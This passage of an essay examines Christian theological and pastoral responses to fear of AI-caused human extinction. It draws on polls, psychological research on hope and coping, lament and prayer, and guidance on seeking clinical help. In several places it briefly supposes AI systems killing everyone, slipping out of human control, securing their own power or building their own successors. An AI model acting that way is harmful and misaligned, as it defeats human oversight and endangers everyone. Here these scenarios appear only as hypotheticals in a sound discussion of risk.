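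Wells's argument uses "the end of the world" in two senses. In Christian teaching, the phrase refers to the day when God judges and renews creation, which only God can bring about, while in the AI debate it means that everyone is dead. Wells shows that AI can't cause the end of the world in the Christian sense, then tells his readers that they need not fear an accidental apocalypse. But if an AI killed everyone and God then renewed creation, his theology would still hold and the forecast that worried his readers would have come true. Askonas relies on the same ambiguity when he denies that people can end the world.

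Wells also contrasts an end that comes through AI with one that comes at God's command, as though it couldn't be both. The Hebrew prophets attributed the burning of Jerusalem both to the Babylonians and to God, who they said had brought the Babylonians against the city.

A believer can rule out extinction only by also assuming that God will not let humanity die out before Christ returns. The former Catholic who argued with Wygnanski had a basis for this in the creed, which says that Christ will judge the living. Mattera's best evidence is the verse in Matthew about God cutting the days short for the sake of his chosen people. He admits that interpreters disagree about whether the chapter concerns the end of the age or the Roman destruction of Jerusalem. The verse is irrelevant to AI if the chapter concerns Jerusalem, and otherwise it supports only what the creed does, that somebody will survive.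 A believer could also argue that a good God would never allow extinction, but God allowed the Black Death to kill perhaps a third of Europe, and it is hard to say how large a share of humanity would be too much for him to allow.

The mistake has practical consequences. Wells still wants guardrails on AI because sinful people will misuse it, but how strict they should be depends on the worst that could happen. If the worst is fraud and power cuts, companies can release their systems and correct faults as they appear, but that approach fails if a fault could kill everyone. A reader who accepts Wells's forecast will reasonably settle for weaker rules than one who accepts only his belief that Christ will return.

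### Accepting the danger

Alan Safahi, who builds AI tools for churches, wrote *Neither Fear Nor Worship* (2026) after a pastor asked him about the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He agrees with the researcher that companies are racing one another and that nobody fully understands these systems, but he offers no forecast. "So I will not tell you the risk is overblown," he writes, because neither he nor anyone else knows.

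Safahi thinks that people who expect doom from AI and people who expect salvation make the same mistake. Both treat AI as something that doesn't answer to human beings, whether as a devil or a god. Leaders who fear it then fail to act, and leaders who are dazzled by it let it make their decisions. That may describe some church leaders, but it doesn't describe the researcher, who was frightened and gave up his job. An engineer can also worry about losing control of an AI without thinking of it as a devil, just as people can worry about a dam bursting without thinking the water is evil.

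The four questions about what a person hopes for can show how these three kinds of reply differ. Watts, Wells and Hu are the clearest examples, though Watts doesn't use the word "hope", so his answers have to come from his argument.

| Question | Watts, in Evangelicals Now | Wells | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person hope for? | That humanity outlasts its machines | Christ's return and a new creation | A good society that survives AI |
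| What does the hope rest on? | The weaknesses of robots | God's rule over history | People's ability to make new laws and institutions |
| Would a worse forecast weaken it? | Yes, if machines could secure their own power | No | Yes, and certain extinction would end it |
| What does it lead the person to do? | Question claims that superintelligence is inevitable | Pray, use AI thoughtfully and support guardrails | Write laws and bring engineers and lawyers together |

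Wells is entitled to his "no" as long as he is hoping for the new creation. Hu's hope is more vulnerable, and because she never mentions God, an unbeliever could share all of it. Nobody quoted in these replies quite says that AI may kill everyone, that the dead will rise even so, and that people should therefore keep working on the danger without needing to be told it is small. Askonas comes closest, since he expects catastrophe within history and places his hope beyond it, but he denies that human beings could end the world. Ruth's position, in which she hopes for the resurrection and also fears extinction, is coherent but seems to be uncommon in print.

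### Proposals and reassurance

Safahi ends by recommending habits to pastors and executives. They should make a person answerable for every decision that affects someone, check what the machine produces, never let it pose as a pastor, and watch how it affects the staff. These are good habits, but they don't address the danger he has just refused to dismiss, because a pastor who checks every AI summary has no influence on whether a company trains a system that improves itself. Safahi says the researcher "did his part" and that everyone else's part is quieter, so he leaves the larger problem to people like the researcher.

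Hill suggests even less. He mentions that 15 Nobel laureates had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, but doesn't say whether Christians should support them. He tells readers to be thankful for their agency and to place their hope in a sovereign and good God. Wright asks for prayer that leaders will be wise, which at least draws attention to the people making the decisions, but he doesn't say what a wise leader would do.

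In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), Ted Peters, Molhoek's co-author, explains why he signed an open letter that Christian leaders sent to President Trump in May 2025. The signatories wanted powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Peters also welcomed a statement that Hinton and more than 91,000 other people had signed by that November. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Peters says Christian theologians should encourage secular efforts of this kind.

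He argues for these measures mainly from human dignity and the common good, and hardly mentions theological hope. This fits Williams's view that love is a better basis for action. The most specific proposal in these replies therefore depends little on the distinction between hope and optimism.

The two texts Peters supports are also hard to reconcile. The Christian leaders told Trump they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, only to accelerate responsibly. That would be compatible with a ban on superintelligence if companies could build useful tools without getting any closer to it. But a system good enough at programming to speed up medical research may also be good enough to help write its own successor, and the signatories would then have to choose between faster medical research and the ban.

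Evangelicals Now reports that 70 British MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and seek an international agreement prohibiting superintelligent AI. Ruth can ask her MP to join them. She can't judge from her hope for the resurrection whether a ban would work better than the slowdown she already supports, so she will have to compare the two on the evidence.

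## Doom anxiety and what hope can do about it

The listener who told N. T. Wright that the future felt dark wanted to know whether something was wrong with her faith. If her fear persists, she may have doom anxiety, which is persistent distress at the thought that something may soon destroy humanity. A more hopeful forecast might relieve it, but nobody can honestly promise her one, so a pastor has to help in another way.

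### Worry is easier to count than distress

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The wording of the question matters a lot. When respondents were asked whether any technology *will* end the human race, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned and only 14% very concerned. Concern also varies with politics. It has risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but has stayed at about 45% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

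People can also expect extinction without seeming very troubled by it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Nearly all of them, 25% of the whole sample, left AI off their list of the two most important issues. The title is unfair to some of these voters, who may have left AI off because they can't pay the rent or because, like Daniel, they have given up.

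A high estimate of the risk doesn't show that someone is distressed about it either. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%. Someone who thinks the odds are even and attends a talk on the subject could be terrified or merely interested.

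Surveys that ask about feelings mostly ask about AI in general:

- In July 2026, 61% of 1,690 American adults agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, 21% of them strongly, according to Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026). Since 48% also said they were excited, at least 9% must have been both.
- In April, 53% of 2,201 adults were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The figures come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026), which found more people anxious about paying their bills (62%).
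- The therapy company Thriveworks put the share of Americans who feel anxious about AI at only one in four, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026).

Researchers in Germany gave a longer questionnaire to 3,270 adults in January 2025. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports an average score of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint. But the questionnaire covers worries such as learning to use AI and losing a job to it, and does not separately measure fear of extinction.

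Headlines can exaggerate anxiety about AI. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI's effects on politics and the economy ranked above the death of a loved one in Chapman University's annual survey of fears. That ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. A man may tell a pollster he fears what AI will do to elections and still sleep well, which he would not do if his daughter were dying.

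To find out how many people have doom anxiety, pollsters would have to ask people how the fear affects their lives. Caroline Hickman and colleagues did this for climate change in 2021, when they surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives, such as their sleep or studies.

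The closest equivalent surveys on AI either don't measure whether distress disrupts people's lives or don't link the disruption to AI. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of more than 3,000 adults, 57% called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, according to MediaPost's *Poll*. Keating (2026) reports in *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI* that a year later, 47% of the 3,132 adults the association surveyed had withdrawn from some kind of social contact. But those adults blamed stress, uncertainty or feeling overwhelmed in general, and money was a more obvious cause than AI.

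Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, says fears about AI have become a regular part of her working day (Coleman, 2026, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*). Her clients live where companies build the technology and have already sought help, so her experience doesn't show how common these fears are elsewhere.

### What psychologists mean by hope

Psychologists measure hope and optimism with different questionnaires. The American psychologist C. R. Snyder described hope as a way of thinking about goals, with two parts he called agency (the determination to pursue a goal) and pathways (the ability to find routes to it). His 1991 scale has twelve statements. Four are about agency, such as whether the person pursues goals energetically, and four are about pathways, such as whether she can think of several ways out of a difficulty. The other four are fillers that disguise the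 test's purpose.

Michael Scheier and Charles Carver measure optimism as a general expectation that good things will happen. Their Life Orientation Test, published in 1985 and revised with Michael Bridges in 1994, includes items on whether a person usually expects the best when things are uncertain and whether she expects things to go wrong for her. It doesn't matter why she expects a good result. A patient who trusts her surgeon may be very optimistic about an operation even though she will be unconscious and unable to help.

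Snyder's concept of hope is fairly close to Aquinas's account of ordinary human hope, in which people keep pursuing a difficult good because they believe they can reach it. But Snyder's scale is a poor measure of theological hope. A dying woman who relies entirely on God and has no plans left would score low on it. A man who overrates his own powers would score high, although Aquinas would call this presumption.

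On the optimism test, a Christian's answer to whether she expects more good than bad may depend on whether she is thinking about next year or about eternity. Both questionnaires also concern the person's own life, so someone can score high without having any hope for humanity. People who score high on either tend to report less anxiety, but studies that find this have not tested hope in God.

### Studies of hope and action

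Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied hope about a shared danger, climate change. In 2012 she published questionnaire studies of 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in Sweden that distinguished two kinds of hope. Constructive hope came from respondents' trust that they and others could do something about the problem. The other kind came from denying that the problem was very serious. Young people with more constructive hope reported doing more for the environment, even after Ojala controlled for their values, knowledge, sex and the influence of people around them. Those with more hope based on denial reported doing less.

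Ojala's distinction matters for preachers. A congregation that feels better because its minister said AI can't kill everyone has the second kind of hope. But the studies measured hope and behavior at a single point in time, so they can't show that hope made anyone act. Perhaps teenagers who already saved energy felt more hopeful because they were doing something. Saving energy is also much easier for a teenager than influencing an AI company.

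Ojala's study of 293 twelve-year-olds, also from 2012, is closer to Ruth's situation. Children who tried to solve the problem, for instance by finding out what they could do, were more engaged but also had more negative feelings. Children who played down the threat were less engaged. Children who looked for meaning and reasons for trust, while still taking the danger seriously, tended to have both more engagement and greater wellbeing. Among the children who worked hardest at solving the problem, those who also looked for meaning and trust were less distressed.

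A Christian could say that hope in God does the same for Ruth. But the children mostly trusted people such as scientists, and the study doesn't show whether trust in God would have the same effect.

In 2019 Jennifer Marlon and colleagues reported that Americans who expected God or nature to solve global warming without human help were less willing to support climate policies or take political action. This kind of trust in God, which is close to presumption, seems to discourage action. In the same study, people who doubted that humanity would do enough tended to be more willing to act, so pessimism did not necessarily stop them. The study doesn't cover people like Ruth, who hopes for the resurrection but doesn't count on God to regulate AI.

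Research on religious coping covers more people, though it concerns illness, bereavement and other personal troubles. Gene Ano and Erin Vasconcelles combined 49 studies in 2005. Positive religious coping, such as seeking God's support, correlated at 0.33 with good adjustment but only −0.12 with bad outcomes such as anxiety and depression. Positive coping therefore accounted for about 1.4% of the differences in distress (0.12 squared). Negative religious coping, such as feeling punished or abandoned by God, correlated at 0.22 with distress.

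Causation could run either way in these correlations, since fear may drive some people to pray and make others feel abandoned. Still, the correlations are a reason not to tell Wright's listener that she is anxious because her faith is weak. Telling her so might add a fear of God's disapproval to her fear of AI.

An experiment can better separate cause from effect. In 2015 Harold Koenig and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 132 people with major depression and a chronic illness to conventional cognitive behavioural therapy or to a version that drew on their religion. Both groups improved by about the same amount on average, so the religious version was a reasonable choice for people who wanted it, but not a clearly better treatment.

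Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns over AI. Only two traits, spirituality and being a woman, noticeably predicted how worried people were, and both effects were very modest. Spirituality is also much broader than Christian hope.

None of these studies tests Christian hope against anxiety about AI, so the claim that it helps is inferred from research on other troubles. To test it directly, researchers could recruit churchgoers who are anxious about AI and randomly assign half to a course on hope and half to meetings of the same length without that teaching, since company alone may calm people. Afterwards they would measure everyone's anxiety, estimate of the risk and willingness to act. If the theologians are right, the course should reduce anxiety more than the meetings do, without lowering people's estimate of the risk or their willingness to act.

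### Lament, prayer and ordinary work

Pastors also have an older method than courses, the lament, in which people complain to God about how bad things are. Psalm 13 asks God "how long" four times, and Psalm 88 ends in darkness without any reassurance. The Old Testament scholar Walter Brueggemann argued in 1986 that churches lose something important when they drop such psalms, because believers who are only allowed to praise God end up approving of things as they are. A frightened person can use a lament to say what she fears in front of people who won't contradict her or tell her to cheer up. This helps because she is less alone with the fear, and she doesn't have to believe that the danger is small.

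Christian prayer can be just as frank. In Gethsemane Jesus asked God to spare him, and he died the next day. Someone who prays as he did can ask for humanity's survival without counting on it. Paul wrote Philippians from prison, unsure whether he would live. He tells his readers to bring their worries to God and says that God's peace will guard their hearts, but he doesn't say they will get what they ask for.

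A church can also offer people work to do together. Molhoek and Peters suggest that members who know about AI explain it to the rest, which would give anxious people facts and somewhere to take their questions. The facts might raise their estimates of the risk, but a group can also write to politicians, look after a member who isn't coping and notice when someone stops attending. Not everyone would look for this help in a church. In the American Psychiatric Association poll, 24% of adults named church as a place where they felt they most belonged, well behind family and friends.

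Leo XIV takes from Tolkien the advice to attend to one's own task, which has a well-known precedent in C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living with the atomic bomb. Lewis said that if the bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible, human things such as praying, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends. He reminded his readers that they were all going to die anyway, many of them unpleasantly. His advice is meant to keep a danger from occupying people's minds all day, including the hours when nobody can do anything about it.

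Lewis's advice is good for someone who reads forecasts at two in the morning, but his argument for it is weaker. He treats the bomb mainly as one more way for each of us to die, and leaves out the possibility that there would be no later generations. He also says little about preventing the war. Ruth can follow the advice without accepting the argument by spending her Tuesday evenings on the campaign and her Wednesdays with her friends.

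### Should a frightened person feel better?

If the danger is real, comfort may do harm. A woman who is afraid of AI might pester her member of parliament until a prayer group calms her down. The danger is then unchanged, but one fewer person is complaining about it. De La Torre makes this charge against hope in general.

The reply is that fear is useful for what it gets people to do, and more fear isn't always more useful. It can make a person look into a danger she would have ignored. Once she has decided what to do, lying awake doesn't help and may leave her too tired to act. Some people, such as a woman in a hospice, can't do anything about AI risk, so they have no reason to stay frightened for the sake of acting on it.

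This is a good reply to the claim that comfort is always wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular comfort is harmless. Some people will certainly pray, feel better and stop writing letters. A pastor can check by asking a few weeks later whether the person still takes the danger as seriously and is still doing her part. If she has stopped only because she feels calmer, the critics are right in her case.

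KIRO 7 describes therapists who recommend keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts. But a therapist who challenges the thought that AI may kill everyone is making a forecast, and has no better grounds for it than a preacher has. Therapists can more reasonably challenge the thought that nothing anyone does could matter, or that something terrible will happen if the client misses a day's news.

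### When to get clinical help

Doctors diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried excessively about several things, on most days, for at least six months. The person must find the worry hard to control, have symptoms such as poor sleep or trouble concentrating, and be in serious distress or unable to function normally. "Excessive" means out of proportion to how likely or how bad the feared event is. This standard is difficult to apply to worry about AI, because extinction is about as bad as an event can be and nobody knows how to calculate its probability.

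The worry's effect on a person's life is a better guide. Marketa Wills, who heads the American Psychiatric Association, advises people to notice when anxiety interferes with their lives. Someone should see a doctor or therapist if fear keeps her from sleeping, eating or working properly, if she has panic attacks or drinks to get through the evening, or if she can't stop checking the news. She doesn't have to wait six months or first decide whether her estimate of the risk is right. Daniel's decision to stop saving for old age isn't an illness in itself, but if he has also lost interest in his friends and everything he used to enjoy, he may be depressed.

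Anyone thinking about suicide needs immediate help from emergency services or a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans (116 123) in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

Keating reports that 47% of AI users in the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey had used AI in a role like that of a mental health professional. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, said such tools may play a supporting part but can't replace a psychologist's judgement or the company of family and friends.

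Some believers worry that going to a therapist means they don't trust God. Aquinas would have disagreed, since he says people may rely on other people as secondary causes while relying on God first. A pastor who suspects that a parishioner is ill can help her make an appointment and keep visiting her afterwards.
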